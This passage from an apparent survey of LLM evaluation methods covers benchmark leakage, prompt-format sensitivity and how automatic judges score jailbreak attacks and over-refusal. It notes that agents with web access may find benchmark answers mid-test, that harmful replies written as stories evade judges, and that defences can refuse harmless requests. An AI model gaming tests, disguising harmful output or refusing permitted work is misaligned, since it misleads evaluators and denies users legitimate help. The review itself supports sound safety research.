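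Memorisation could explain the drops. So could ordinary sensitivity to wording, since a model that has never seen a question may still find one version easier to follow than another. Two further results could have helped to separate these explanations, but neither did:

- Older benchmarks, which have had more time to leak, tended to have more models with drops. But the correlation across the six benchmarks was only −0.33 and not statistically significant.
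- Changing the wording had similar effects on questions from the benchmarks' training sets and test sets. Developers may legitimately train on the former, so a larger effect there would have pointed to memorisation. The similarity could mean that the models had memorised neither set, or that both had leaked.

The rewordings may also be at fault. Lunardi and colleagues checked them mainly by examining how the models' answers varied, and say that manual checks are still to come. They also instructed GPT-4o mini to avoid negations, which is awkward when a question asks which option is not true.

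A better design would reword both old public items and comparable new ones. In an invented example, rewording lowers a model's score from 85% to 78% on the old items and from 76% to 74% on the new ones. The 2-point drop on the new items cannot come from memorised test questions, so it estimates the effect of rewording alone. The drop on the old items is 5 points larger, and this difference is a reasonable estimate of the model's gain from knowing the published wording. This only works if the rewordings are equally faithful in both sets. The model could also have memorised answers in a form that survives rewording, in which case 5 points underestimates the total gain from leakage.

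### What the remedies cost

Each remedy closes some routes and makes the benchmark harder to inspect or its scores harder to compare.

| Remedy | What it prevents | Cost in transparency | Cost in comparability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private test set | Copies and rewordings of the items in training data | Outsiders cannot check the prompts or labels | Only the owner can add a model to the ranking |
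| Periodic release | The same, until developers train on the new items | Small, if the owner publishes old batches | Scores from different dates are on different scales |
| Disjoint training and test splits | Tuning on the test prompts, if developers respect the split | None | Small, if everyone uses the same split |
| Generated variants | Memorisation of fixed items | The generator can be public, but nobody may have checked each item | Testers need the same variants or enough to average out differences |

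Keeping a test set private makes it less transparent, which is a serious drawback because errors in prompts are common. Chouldechova and colleagues could show that some "forbidden" prompts broke no rule only because those prompts were public. In a private set, a faulty prompt may lower every model's score for years without anyone outside noticing. Developers can also still tune their models repeatedly against a private set if they may submit as many versions as they like. Testing a commercial model normally means sending the prompts to its developer, so the test set's owner has to trust the developer not to keep them.

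Keeping a test set private may not be enough when the system under test has tools. Angulo and colleagues point out that an agent with web access may find a benchmark's answers during the test, which no check of its training data can reveal. The tester has to block network access or review the records of the agent's actions. A refusal benchmark that sends a single prompt to a model without tools does not have this problem.

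Releasing new test prompts periodically works best for subjects that keep producing new material. LiveBench, a general benchmark, adds questions from recent sources every month. This works less well for harmful requests, because people ask for the same kinds of help each year and a new batch may be mostly rewordings of the last.

Disjoint splits take the least effort of any remedy, but they are also the easiest to misuse. A random split of one dataset keeps identical prompts apart, but both halves share a source and a style, so the test will overstate robustness to prompts from elsewhere. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) uses a stricter split, training models on prompts built from HarmBench and measuring attacks on two other datasets, ClearHarm and WildGuardTest. Without an agreed split, researchers tend to choose their own prompts. Beyer and colleagues found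 papers that used 40, 50, 100 or 159 prompts, often with little explanation, and recommend that new datasets come with small, predefined development and test sets.

Generated variants suit arithmetic, where a program can change the numbers and compute the new answer. They are riskier for language tasks, where a program's edits can easily reverse the correct label. Angulo and colleagues recommend publishing the generator so that others can produce fresh items, and they consider this a remedy for models that have learned a template. That seems too optimistic, because a developer can train a model on thousands of items from the same generator, and fresh items will then follow a template the model has already seen.

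Private sets and splits work better together. The owner of a collection of 1,000 harmful prompts could check them all, divide them at random, publish half for development and keep the other half private. Each developer could submit one version of a model per release. If attacks succeed on 2% of the public half and 9% of the private half, the random split makes differences in style or difficulty an unlikely explanation. The 7-point gap would be much better evidence of leakage or repeated tuning than the gap between Young's two sets. Publishing the private half when it is replaced would let others check its prompts for errors.

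## Comparing models under different prompt formats

Even when test items are valid and have not leaked, two models' scores may not be comparable because the testers presented the items in different formats. A prompt format consists of choices about presentation that should leave an item's content and right answer unchanged:

- the wording of the instruction
- separators, spacing and capital letters, such as "Answer:" or "ANSWER -"
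- the labels on the answer options, and the order of the options
- worked examples, if there are any
- the system message, a standing text that a developer or operator puts before the user's prompt
- the chat template, the markers that show the model where each message begins and ends

Testers also choose an answer-extraction rule, which the harness uses to read an answer out of the model's reply. They must set this rule together with the labels, since a rule that matches only letters will miss a "4".

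The two prompts below present the same invented item in formats from Parupudi's *There Is No Neutral Harness* (2026).

```
Question: Which gas do plants absorb for photosynthesis?
A. Oxygen
B. Carbon dioxide
C. Nitrogen
D. Helium
Answer with the letter only:
```

```
Question: Which gas do plants absorb for photosynthesis?
1. Helium
2. Oxygen
3. Nitrogen
4. Carbon dioxide
Answer (1-4):
```

Some harnesses use likelihood scoring instead of having the model write a reply. In Parupudi's version, the model receives only the question and the word "Answer:". The harness calculates the model's average loss on each option as a continuation and takes the option with the lowest loss as the model's answer. The options never appear together in the model's input, so a question like "Which of these statements is true?" becomes a different and probably harder task.

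### Early evidence

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, changed only the separators, spacing, capitals and list-item labels in prompts. For each of 53 tasks, they drew ten formats at random and measured the spread between the highest and lowest accuracy. The median spread was 7.5 points, and the largest was 76 points, for LLaMA-2-13B. Larger models, more worked examples and instruction tuning did not remove this sensitivity.

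Prompt format also changed which model scored higher. In 14% of cases where either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led by at least two points in one format, the other led by at least two points in another format. How well a format worked for one model was only weakly related to how well it worked for another.

*State of What Art?* (Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) changed the wording of the instruction instead. GPT-3.5 wrote about 5,000 paraphrases, and a human annotator accepted 87% of them. The full study covered 20 models and 39 tasks. In one case, replacing "excludes" with "lacks" lowered the average score of Flan-T5-large by 28% and raised that of the larger Flan-T5-XL by 46%.

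Kendall's W measures how well the paraphrases agreed on the order of the models. It is 1 if every paraphrase gives the same ranking and close to 0 if the rankings are unrelated. It ranged from 0.27 to 0.54 on ten simple language tasks and from 0.63 to 0.87 on fifteen harder ones. On 15 of these 25 tasks, at least one pair of paraphrases ranked the models in mostly opposite orders. That result is less striking, because 200 paraphrases make almost 20,000 pairs, and with only 100 items per paraphrase, the most discordant pair will disagree partly by chance.

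These models are now several generations old. Mizrahi and colleagues also scored many tasks strictly, requiring an exact match with the expected answer. Later studies have therefore examined whether current models are still sensitive to format, and how much of the effect comes from the scoring.

### Twelve models in 26 configurations

Parupudi's August 2026 preprint tests twelve open models from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Mistral families. Each model answered the same 3,679 four-option questions, drawn from ARC, HellaSwag, MMLU and TruthfulQA, in 26 configurations. Twenty-four of these combine four templates that ask for a reply with six orders of the options, and the other two each use a different template with likelihood scoring. Parupudi calls the design a "fragility grid" and argues that a tester could defend any of the 26 configurations.

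| Format | Configurations | Ranked first | Accuracy of the first-ranked model | Lead over the next model, in items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters with full stops | 6 | gemma4-31b in all 6 | 87–89% | 158–206 |
| Letters in parentheses | 6 | gemma4-31b in all 6 | 81–82% | 187–240 |
| Longer instruction, with letters | 6 | gemma4-31b in 4, qwen3-14b in 2 | 74–75% | 7–27 |
| Digits | 6 | qwen3-14b in all 6 | 60–63% | 91–292 |
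| Likelihood scoring | 2 | llama3.3-70b and mixtral-8x7b in 1 each | 61% | 1 and 3 |

Across all configurations, gemma4-31b's accuracy ranged from 31% to 89%. Four models ranked first in at least one configuration. One of them, mixtral-8x7b, ranked eleventh in the reference configuration, which uses letters followed by full stops and keeps the options in their original order.

Some of these results depend on the two likelihood configurations. Without them, only two models ever come first. Gemma4-31b's low of 31% probably comes from likelihood scoring too, since the model fell to ninth and tenth place in those configurations. Parupudi acknowledges that readers who reject likelihood scoring for chat models will see a smaller effect.

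The remaining effect is large. In one configuration with digit labels, gemma4-31b ranked below a second-place model that scored 52.5%, so its accuracy varied by at least 36 points even among the configurations that require a reply. It led llama3.3-70b by 4.8 points in the reference configuration but fell behind in eight others, which the rankings imply were the six with digit labels and the two with likelihood scoring. Some gaps were more dependable. For example, mixtral-8x7b's 8.2-point lead over llama3.2-3b survived in all 26 configurations.

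Parupudi also asks which items produce the gap between neighbouring models on the leaderboard. An item is stable for a model if the model gets it right in all 26 configurations or wrong in all 26. The rest of the gap comes from unstable items:

unstable share of gap = 1 − (lead on items stable for both models / lead on all items)

In the reference configuration, gemma4-31b got 176 more items right than llama3.3-70b. Only 75 items were stable for both models, and gemma4-31b led by one on those, so 99.4% of the gap (1 − 1/176) came from items that were unstable for at least one model. This share averages 95.7% over the ten neighbouring pairs with any gap. Parupudi concludes that the stable items do not establish the order of neighbouring models, but does not claim that the models are equally capable.

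The 95.7% figure is less damning than it seems, because about 96% of all items were unstable for at least one model in an average pair. A gap spread evenly over the whole test would have given almost the same figure.

The definition of "stable" is also too strict to detect most real differences between models. The six orders put each option first at least once, so a model that always picks the first option, regardless of the question, gets every item right in some configurations and wrong in others. If this model is compared with a perfect one, no item is stable for both, and the entire gap between them counts as unstable. Comparing the models' average scores across formats would be more informative.

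The likelihood configurations also make it harder for an item to count as stable. Parupudi does not report the split without them, but has released the results for every item, so others could calculate it.

### Sensitive models or faulty scoring

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the reported sensitivity to prompt format comes from how replies are scored. They tested seven models, four of them open, on six benchmarks with twelve prompt templates each. On five of the benchmarks, they compared a conventional scoring method with a language-model judge, which read each reply and decided whether it matched the reference answer.

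On ARC, a set of school science questions, Gemma 2 9B's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% with conventional scoring, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation was half a point. (Hua and colleagues give the range with the judge as 17 points, which is impossible with so small a standard deviation over twelve templates. They probably meant 1.7.)

They also ranked the models under each template and calculated the average correlation between these rankings. Each row below uses the same models for both methods.

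| Benchmark | Models | Conventional scoring | Model judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | 4 | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA | 4 | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA | 4 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| NarrativeQA | 4 | 0.59 | 0.87 |
| MATH | 7 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

Hua and colleagues blame both likelihood scoring and rigid answer matching, but the evidence differs by benchmark. The conventional method for the first three benchmarks was likelihood scoring, so their results provide little evidence about rigid matching. NarrativeQA is a better example of that problem, because its conventional score gives "Fifty years" only half marks when the reference answer is "50 years". On MATH, the conventional method recognises equivalent mathematical expressions and did as well as the judge.

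Some sensitivity to the template remained even when people marked the answers. For each benchmark, annotators read one model's replies to 50 questions under all twelve templates. The replies were all correct or all wrong for 86% of questions on ARC, 52% on GPQA and 73% overall. The template therefore affected whether the model was correct on about a quarter of the questions. These changes don't show up in average accuracy when they cancel out.

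The two papers agree that likelihood scoring causes much of the variation, but Parupudi treats it as one legitimate choice among several, while Hua and colleagues treat it as a source of error. Their results conflict more directly on generated replies. In Parupudi's results, switching the option labels from letters to digits lowered the best model's accuracy from about 88% to 62% and changed which model ranked first in every option order. Four of Hua and colleagues' twelve templates also number the options, yet Gemma 2's accuracy hardly varied between templates when a model judged the replies.

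Answer extraction may explain part of this conflict. Parupudi's harness cut each reply off after eight tokens and searched it for a standalone letter from A to D or a digit from 1 to 4. If a model wrote "carbon dioxide" instead of "4", its answer counted as wrong. The rule for letters also converts the reply to capitals before searching. If it takes the first match, as such rules usually do, it would record "It is a gas, so B" as answer A. A judge would probably identify the intended answer in both replies.

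The studies also used different models, and Parupudi's detailed list of settings does not mention chat templates. Rerunning the digit prompts with longer replies and a judge would show how much of the drop remains.

Hua and colleagues did not vary the order of the options, and evidence on how much order matters is mixed. In Parupudi's grid, order mattered least. On average, models answered 60% of items correctly in all six orders, 40% under all four reply templates, and 31% under the reference template and both likelihood templates. Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*, found that order mattered most. They measured how often a model gave its most common answer to an item. On three benchmarks with right answers, this was 49% when they changed the order, 83% when they changed the labels and 94% when they paraphrased the instruction.

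The 49% is surprisingly low, because models that are right in all six orders on 60% of items would score at least about 70% on this measure. Kamal and colleagues may have compared the letters a model chose after each reordering instead of the text beside them, which would make a model that always chose the right text look inconsistent. Their description of the scoring does not rule this out.

Extraction errors also affect robustness scores, since altered prompts can produce replies in the wrong form, as in PromptRobust. Suppose a model answers 200 base prompts, with 170 right, 20 wrong and 10 replies that the harness cannot read. On the altered prompts, it gets 140 right and 22 wrong, with 38 unreadable. If unreadable replies count as wrong, accuracy falls from 85% to 70%, a performance drop rate (PDR) of 18%. Among readable replies alone, accuracy falls from 89.5% to 86.4%, a PDR of only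 3%. The lower figure may understate the drop, since the model may be more likely to give unreadable replies to hard items. Testers should publish the number of unreadable replies so that readers can see how much they affect the PDR.

### Attack success rates under different settings

Small differences in setup also affect refusal tests. Beyer and colleagues ran an automated attack called GCG against Llama 3.1 8B on 100 requests from HarmBench, changing one setting at a time. They counted a request as a success if the attack produced a working prompt at any step.

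| Change from the reference setup | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 77% |
| Chat template from the Hugging Face software library, instead of Meta's | 85% |
| Token filter from a widely used version of the attack | 78% |
| Token filter that allows non-ASCII characters | 73% |
| Model weights stored with 8 bits each, instead of 16 | 71% |
| No system message | 47% |

The token filter determines which pieces of text the attack may use. A strict filter excludes sequences that a user could not produce by typing. Storing the weights with fewer bits saves memory but makes the model's calculations less precise.

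With 100 requests, the standard error of a rate near 77% is about 4 points, so chance could explain some of the smaller differences. The 30-point fall without a system message is much too large to be due to chance. If researchers tested a useless defence without a system message and took the undefended result from a paper that used the Hugging Face template, they could report that the defence had cut the attack success rate (ASR) from 85% to 47%.

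Some of these faults are hard to see. For example, Llama 2 begins every reply with a whitespace token that does not show up in the text. When Beyer and colleagues did not account for this token, the attack success rate after 250 steps was 63%, compared with 91% when they handled it correctly.

### How a format can reverse a robustness comparison

In robustness tests, the prompt format can affect scores on both clean and altered prompts.

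| Model | Format 1, clean → altered | PDR | Format 2, clean → altered | PDR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 → 70 | 12.5% | 74 → 70 | 5.4% |
| B | 78 → 71 | 9.0% | 79 → 73 | 7.6% |

Model A looks less robust than B in format 1 and more robust in format 2. If one paper tests A in format 2 and another tests B in format 1, a reader comparing their results will see a performance drop rate (PDR) of 5.4% for A and 9.0% for B, but cannot tell whether the difference comes from the models or the formats. With the formats swapped, the PDR would be 12.5% for A and 7.6% for B, and A would look less robust.

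Model A scores 70 on altered prompts in both formats, so its PDR changes only because its clean score does. Model B scores higher on altered prompts in both formats, so it is the better choice for a user who wants the most correct answers on those prompts, even though the ranking by PDR changes with the format.

Choosing a format for its high clean score can also exaggerate the drop. PromptRobust, for example, kept only the best-scoring instructions as its base prompts. Such instructions often score well partly by luck or because they suit the model unusually well, so replacing one with almost any other wording tends to lower the score. Testers can estimate this effect by also trying instructions that they did not select for their scores.

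### Testing across many formats

The most direct remedy is to test every model in every format. Testers can then compare models within each format and see whether the ranking changes between formats. This takes a lot of computation. Parupudi's grid required more than 1.1 million scored answers, even without adversarial prompts. Adaptive attacks would require much more, because an alteration that makes a model fail in one format may not work in another, so testers have to repeat the search for each format.

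Testers can reduce the cost by sampling formats. Sclar and colleagues built FormatSpread, a tool that searches for a model's best and worst formats on a fixed budget. It tests formats on small batches of items, using the results so far to choose a format that has a good chance of being the best for the next batch. Halfway through the budget, it switches to finding the worst format the same way. On GPT-3.5, it searched 320 formats for each of 53 tasks at an average cost of less than $10 per task, and found a median spread of 6.4 points.

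Testers should report how many formats they tried along with the spread, because the spread can only grow as they try more. They should also report the mean and the worst result, because readers have different needs. Mizrahi and colleagues point out that a company building one product may care most about a model's score with its best instruction, while a model's developer may care about its performance across many instructions. On the simple language tasks, LLaMA-based models matched T5-based models when each used its best instruction, but the LLaMA-based models had lower average scores.

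In a robustness test, the tester should calculate the drop in score from clean to altered prompts within each format before summarising across formats. Subtracting the worst altered score in one format from the best clean score in another would mix the effect of the alteration with that of the format.

PromptEval, the method in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* (2024), estimates the whole distribution of scores from a small share of the possible runs. It tests each format on only some of the items and fits a statistical model to predict the missing results. In its simplest form, the model is:

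probability of a right answer = 1 / (1 + e^−(aᵢ − dⱼ))

Here aᵢ is how well the tested model does in format i, and dⱼ is the difficulty of item j. Testing 100 formats on 1,000 items each would take 100,000 runs. With only 3,000 runs, each format gets 30 items, and at 80% accuracy a score based on 30 items has a standard error of about 7 points. PromptEval can do better because it uses results from other formats to estimate whether those 30 items were easy or hard. In its developers' experiments, it gave accurate estimates with as many runs as two to four single-prompt evaluations.

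The method does not determine which formats belong in the sample. The simple equation assumes that a format makes every item harder or easier by the same amount on this scale. Digit labels might violate that assumption if they mainly confuse models when the options are numbers.

### One template for all or each model's own

Sclar and colleagues' results suggest that any single prompt format will suit some models better than others, so giving every model the same format may not be fair. But if developers choose the whole format for their own models, they can pick one that raises the benchmark score without helping ordinary users. Benchmarks should probably use different rules for different parts of the format.

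Each model should be tested with its own chat template. It was trained on that template's markers, so using the wrong ones is closer to a software bug than a fair test condition. Beyer and colleagues also recommend following the developer's instructions on system messages, which differ even within one model family. Beyer and colleagues left out the system message for Llama 2, as recommended, and included one in their reference setup for Llama 3.1.

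Including the recommended system message makes sense when testing how a model behaves when used as its developer intends. But anyone running an open model can delete the message, so testers should report the attack success rate both with and without it. Testers may not be able to remove the system message from commercial models. Mizrahi and colleagues left such models out of their main study partly because providers reportedly alter users' prompts in undisclosed ways. If a provider does this, the score measures the whole service rather than the model alone.

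Users will vary instruction wording, answer labels and option order whatever the developer recommends, so testers should give every model the same random sample of these formats. They should fix the rule for extracting answers before they see any results. They should also publish at least one complete input exactly as the model received it, including the system message and all template markers, so that readers can check details that a written description can easily leave out.

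## Judging whether an attack succeeded

After a refusal test collects a model's responses, a judge decides which of them give the harmful help requested. Having people read thousands of responses is slow and expensive, so most researchers use a program as the judge, and its mistakes directly affect the attack success rate (ASR). A judge's false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of failed attacks it counts as successes, and its false-negative rate (FNR) is the share of successful attacks it counts as failures.

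### Four kinds of judge

Researchers use four kinds of judge to decide whether an attack succeeded. A keyword rule counts a response as a success unless it contains a stock refusal such as "I'm sorry". A trained classifier is a model tuned on labelled responses, and a model judge is a general-purpose language model with grading instructions. Human raters are the fourth kind, and researchers use them to check the others. *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti et al., 2024) compared six automatic judges with the majority vote of three experts on 300 responses, 110 of which the experts considered harmful.

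| Judge | Kind | Agreement with experts | FPR | FNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| String matching | Keyword rule | 56.0% | 64.2% | 9.1% |
| Llama Guard | Trained classifier | 72.0% | 9.0% | 60.9% |
| HarmBench | Trained classifier | 78.3% | 26.8% | 12.7% |
| Llama Guard 2 | Trained classifier | 87.7% | 13.2% | 10.9% |
| GPT-4 | Model judge | 90.3% | 10.0% | 9.1% |
| Llama 3 70B | Model judge | 90.7% | 11.6% | 5.5% |

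The keyword rule counted nearly two-thirds of the failures as successes, because a response can avoid the stock phrases and still be useless. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) reports a similar pattern on 100 responses. Its keyword rule had an FPR of 53.2%, compared with 4.8% for GPT-4, and both missed 13.2% of the successes. Keyword rules can also undercount successes. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a comparison in which a keyword rule gave a jailbreak an ASR of zero against every model, while another judge gave it an ASR as high as 43%.

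Llama Guard agreed with the experts on 72% of the 300 responses, but a judge that called every attack a failure would have agreed on 190, or 63%. Some trained classifiers were built for content moderation, which is a different task. Mu (2026) points out in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* that a response can contain toxic language without answering the request, or give a harmful answer in neutral language.

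The human experts in Chao and colleagues' study agreed with one another about 95% of the time, so a judge that disagrees with their majority vote on 5% of responses may be no worse than a human rater.

### Writing down what counts as success

Measuring a judge's accuracy requires first deciding which responses count as successes, and researchers decide this differently. The StrongREJECT judge gives refusals a score of zero and rates other responses on how specific and convincing they are. JailbreakRadar, another judge in Mu's comparison, counts incomplete or fictionalised help as a success if it is relevant and adds something not already in the prompt. In the human labels for *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), a study of judge errors, malicious code that would not run could still count as harmful if the model had tried to comply.

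A judge's measured accuracy depends on whether partial help counts as a successful attack. Suppose 30 of 100 responses give full help, 20 give partial help and 50 give none, and a judge flags the 50 that give any help. If partial help counts as success, the judge is 100% accurate. If only full help counts, the same judge is 80% accurate on the same responses, with a false positive rate of 29% (20 of 70).

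A written criterion should cover partial help, false or unworkable instructions, and fiction. It also has to be sensible, because a precise criterion can have nothing to do with safety. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of counting a response as undesirable if it contains the word "hibiscus". No criterion for responses will help if the request breaks no rule.

Mu tested six judges against the same human labels, counting partial success as success. JADES was the most accurate. It splits a request into weighted sub-questions and scores the response on each. It agreed with the human labels on 92.3% of 400 responses in one set and 95.2% of 330 in another. JADES's developers built the first set, which may have favoured it, but it also came first on the second set, which a rival judge's developers built.

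Accuracy is less informative on that second set because only 73 of the 330 responses were successes, so a judge that called every response a failure would be 78% accurate. JailbreakBench's grading prompt was 85.5% accurate, but only 64.7% of the responses it flagged as successes actually were. Mu ran the prompt with a different model from the one Chao and colleagues had chosen, so this result is evidence about the grading procedure rather than their original judge.

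### How judge errors change the attack success rate

Let α be the true success rate under the written criterion, and let TPR, the true-positive rate, be the share of true successes that the judge catches (1 − FNR). A share α of all responses are successes, and the judge flags a fraction TPR of them. The remaining 1 − α are failures, and it wrongly flags a fraction FPR of those. Adding the two gives:

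expected ASR = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

Chouldechova and colleagues use this formula to show how two equally safe systems can get different scores. In their example, attacks succeed half the time against both systems (α = 0.5), and the judge is 80% accurate on each system's responses. The rates below are the only ones that fit it.

| System | TPR | FPR | Judge's accuracy | Expected ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
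| A | 0.76 | 0.16 | 80% | 0.38 + 0.08 = 0.46 |
| B | 0.90 | 0.30 | 80% | 0.45 + 0.15 = 0.60 |

System B appears 14 points less safe only because the judge flags its responses more readily. Reporting that the judge was equally accurate on both systems would not reveal this problem, so testers need to publish the judge's true-positive and false-positive rates for each system.

False positives distort ASR most when a model is robust. If attacks succeed 2% of the time and the judge has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 10%, the expected ASR is 11.6%, and about 85% of the flagged responses are failed attacks. If attacks succeed only 1% of the time, the expected ASR is 10.8%. A test of a few hundred requests would be very unlikely to detect this difference of 0.8 percentage points, even though the true success rate of one model is twice that of the other.

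### Correcting for judge error

Rearranging the formula gives an estimate of the true success rate:

α = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

This is (0.46 − 0.16) / 0.60 for system A and (0.60 − 0.30) / 0.60 for system B, both of which equal 0.5. Epidemiologists have long used the same correction, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, for imperfect medical tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends using it for model judges, estimating the error rates from a calibration set of human-labelled responses and reporting a confidence interval.

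The correction requires a judge that does better than guessing, a condition that *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) writes as TPR > FPR. The corrected estimate becomes unstable as the difference between the two rates, called Youden's J, approaches zero. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, notes that the estimate's variance grows as 1/J². An error of one percentage point in the measured ASR becomes 1.7 points after correction when J = 0.6, and 10 points when J = 0.1. The estimate can even be negative, for example when the measured ASR is 5% and the estimated FPR is 8%.

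Correcting a result with the judge's error rates from a different system can make it less accurate. If a tester measures the judge's error rates on system A and applies them to system B, B's corrected attack success rate is (0.60 − 0.16) / 0.60, or 73%, which is further from the true rate than the uncorrected 60%.

Fiedler found a real case of this with judges that marked answers to MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. On biology questions, one judge had a J of 0.09 for Gemma 3 12B's answers and 0.38 for Qwen 2.5 7B's. In one comparison, sharing a calibration set between the models produced a confident estimate in the wrong direction. Testers should therefore label some responses from every model they compare, which takes up much of the time that an automatic judge was meant to save.

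### When the responses change

A judge's error rates can change even when the harmful content stays the same. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, had a language model rewrite 100 responses from the JailbreakBench set, half of them harmful, as bullet points, news reports or stories. People who could not see the old labels then labelled the new versions, and 99% to 100% of their labels matched the old ones.

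The judges were less consistent. When responses were written as stories, the HarmBench classifier's FNR rose from 0.12 to 0.36, so it missed 12 more of the 50 harmful responses. ShieldGemma's FNR rose from 0.50 to 0.70 and WildGuard's from 0.02 to 0.12. The HarmBench classifier also made fewer false positives on the stories. A model that answered in stories would therefore have looked safer, with a measured ASR of 39% instead of 55%, even though the true rate was 50% in both cases. Bullet points made all four judges slightly more accurate.

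Eiras and colleagues also tried to mislead the judges by adding harmless text to the responses. In one version of this test, WildGuard missed every harmful response, although it had been the most accurate of the four judges on the original responses.

A judge's accuracy can also depend on which model produced the responses. *MultiBreak* (2026), a benchmark of multi-turn jailbreaks, compares GPT-4.1-mini's verdicts with human ones. The two agreed on 91.3% of GPT-4.1-mini's own responses but only 13.4% of DeepSeek-7B's. The judge had an FPR of zero on the DeepSeek responses, so every disagreement was a successful attack that it missed. Its verdicts would give an ASR of at most 13%, while the human verdicts would give at least 87%. Such a large, one-sided disagreement suggests that the judge and the human raters were using different criteria.

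Differences between judges can change a study's conclusion. Beyer and colleagues re-examined a published comparison of two commercial models on 313 harmful requests. An automatic judge rated OpenAI's o1 safe on about 88% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on about 79%, a gap too large to put down to chance. Human raters rated them safe on 92% and 90%, a gap that chance could easily explain. Chouldechova and colleagues cite another case, in which a jailbreak's ASR was 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet when scored by a keyword rule, but 64% and 36% when scored by a model judge.

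### Judges on attacked models

*A Coin Flip for Safety* examines shifts in attacks, target models and kinds of harmful request together. The researchers ran five attacks on four open models, using 100 requests from HarmBench. People rated 6,642 responses from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), with 3 or more counting as harmful. In a check of 90 labelling assignments, the researchers agreed with the hired labellers 95% of the time on whether responses were harmful.

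They then tested four judges on 2,746 of these responses, half harmful and half harmless, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. When the attack was just the unaltered request, the HarmBench classifier's accuracy ranged from 45% on Llama 3.1 8B's responses to 58% on Gemma 27B's. A different threshold for calling a response harmful would not have helped much. They also measured AUROC, the probability that a judge scores a random harmful response above a random harmless one, for which guessing would give 0.5. For the judge JailJudge on Llama's responses, it ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 depending on the attack.

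The paper claims that judges do little better than a coin flip, but people labelled only responses that the StrongREJECT judge had already flagged. This excludes most plain refusals and other easy cases, so the set is probably hard for similar judges, just as AdvGLUE is hard for models like those used to build it. In Mu's study, the HarmBench classifier agreed with people on 88.3% of the first set, which includes refusals.

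The attack success rate (ASR) is calculated from flagged responses. Of the 6,642 responses the StrongREJECT judge flagged, people rated 1,437 harmful and 5,205 harmless, so the judge's precision was only about 22%. (The paper prints the harmful and harmless percentages the wrong way round.)

### Remedies for judge error

*A Coin Flip for Safety* proposes multiplying the ASR by the judge's precision. On Gemma 3 1B, this moved Best-of-N, an attack that tries many variants of a request, from the highest ASR to the lowest. The adjustment removes false positives but does not add back successes the judge missed. For system A above, precision is 0.38 / 0.46, or 83%, and the adjusted ASR is 0.38, below the true 0.5. Precision also depends on how often attacks really succeed, so a figure from one model or attack should not be used for another.

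A second proposal is to collect several flagged responses per request instead of stopping at the first. If each flag has a 22% chance of being right and the errors are independent, ten flags have a 92% chance of including at least one real success. But errors on the same request are unlikely to be independent, because a judge that misclassifies one response will tend to misclassify similar ones.

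The third is to use requests that judges handle well. ReliableBench keeps the 41 requests on which the four judges were most accurate, which raises their average accuracy to 70% from either 57% or 53% (the paper gives both figures). Some of this gain is probably luck, because the researchers used the same labels to choose the requests and to measure the improvement, but the selected requests remained easier to judge across different attacks and models. An accuracy of 70% is still poor, corresponding to a J of only 0.4 if the data are balanced. Dropping hard-to-judge requests may also remove subtle harms that a safety test should cover.

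Combining judges did not solve the problem, because they tend to make the same mistakes. On some requests, the four judges agreed almost unanimously and were consistently wrong. JudgeStressTest, a second set for testing new judges, contains 971 responses that at most one of the four labelled correctly.

Beyer and colleagues recommend checking the judge by hand on a small sample, such as 100 responses, for each new attack, defence or model. The sample should include responses that the judge did not flag, because checking only the flagged ones gives the precision but not the rate of missed successes. The correction formula requires both error rates.

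### Refusing too much

Even with a perfect judge, a low ASR is not enough to show that a model is robust in a useful sense, because a model that refuses everything scores zero. Testers therefore need a companion measure, the over-refusal rate, which is the share of harmless prompts that a model refuses. Some invented results show why:

| System | ASR | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 30% | 4% |
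| Defence X | 5% | 45% |
| Defence Y | 8% | 6% |
| Refuses everything | 0% | 100% |

X beats Y if they are judged only by attack success rate (ASR), but most developers would prefer Y. Beyer and colleagues found that many papers on defences report general capability scores but no over-refusal rate. Capability scores would not necessarily reveal X's over-refusal, because the test questions, on subjects such as school science, seldom sound dangerous.

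*XSTest* (2023) is the best-known test for over-refusal. It has 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones, such as "How do I stab a balloon to make it pop?", and 200 unsafe prompts. The unsafe prompts are needed because a model that answers everything would get a perfect score on the safe ones. *XSTest* attributes false refusals to oversensitivity to certain words. One configuration of Llama 2 called a question about how to blow up a balloon "not meaningful", while another answered it.

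JailbreakBench matches its harmful requests with harmless ones on the same topics. For example, it pairs a request to outline a fake charity for personal gain with a request to describe businesses that have illegally used charitable donations. Chao and colleagues acknowledge that some of the 100 harmless requests are borderline and that developers may disagree about whether a model should refuse them.

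XSTest's prompts are mostly clearer than those in larger sets, which often contain ambiguous items, such as a request for an email that resembles a phishing attempt "to understand the warning signs better". However, XSTest's small size makes models hard to separate. Beyer and colleagues estimate that o1 answered 232 of the 250 safe prompts and Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 222, a difference that could be due to chance. They also point out that the prompts are short, repetitive and in English, and that the set does not include longer conversations. *CourtGuard* (2026), which presents a system for applying safety policies, reports that most of the likely disputes over XSTest's labels involve prompts that are safe but sensitive, for example where it is unclear whether information is public or private.

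XSTest and JailbreakBench's harmless requests would not reveal that a defence refuses anything worded like a jailbreak. A defence that rejected all role-play could score well on both sets and still refuse a novelist's harmless requests. Testers can check for this by wording harmless requests like the attacks and counting how many the model refuses.

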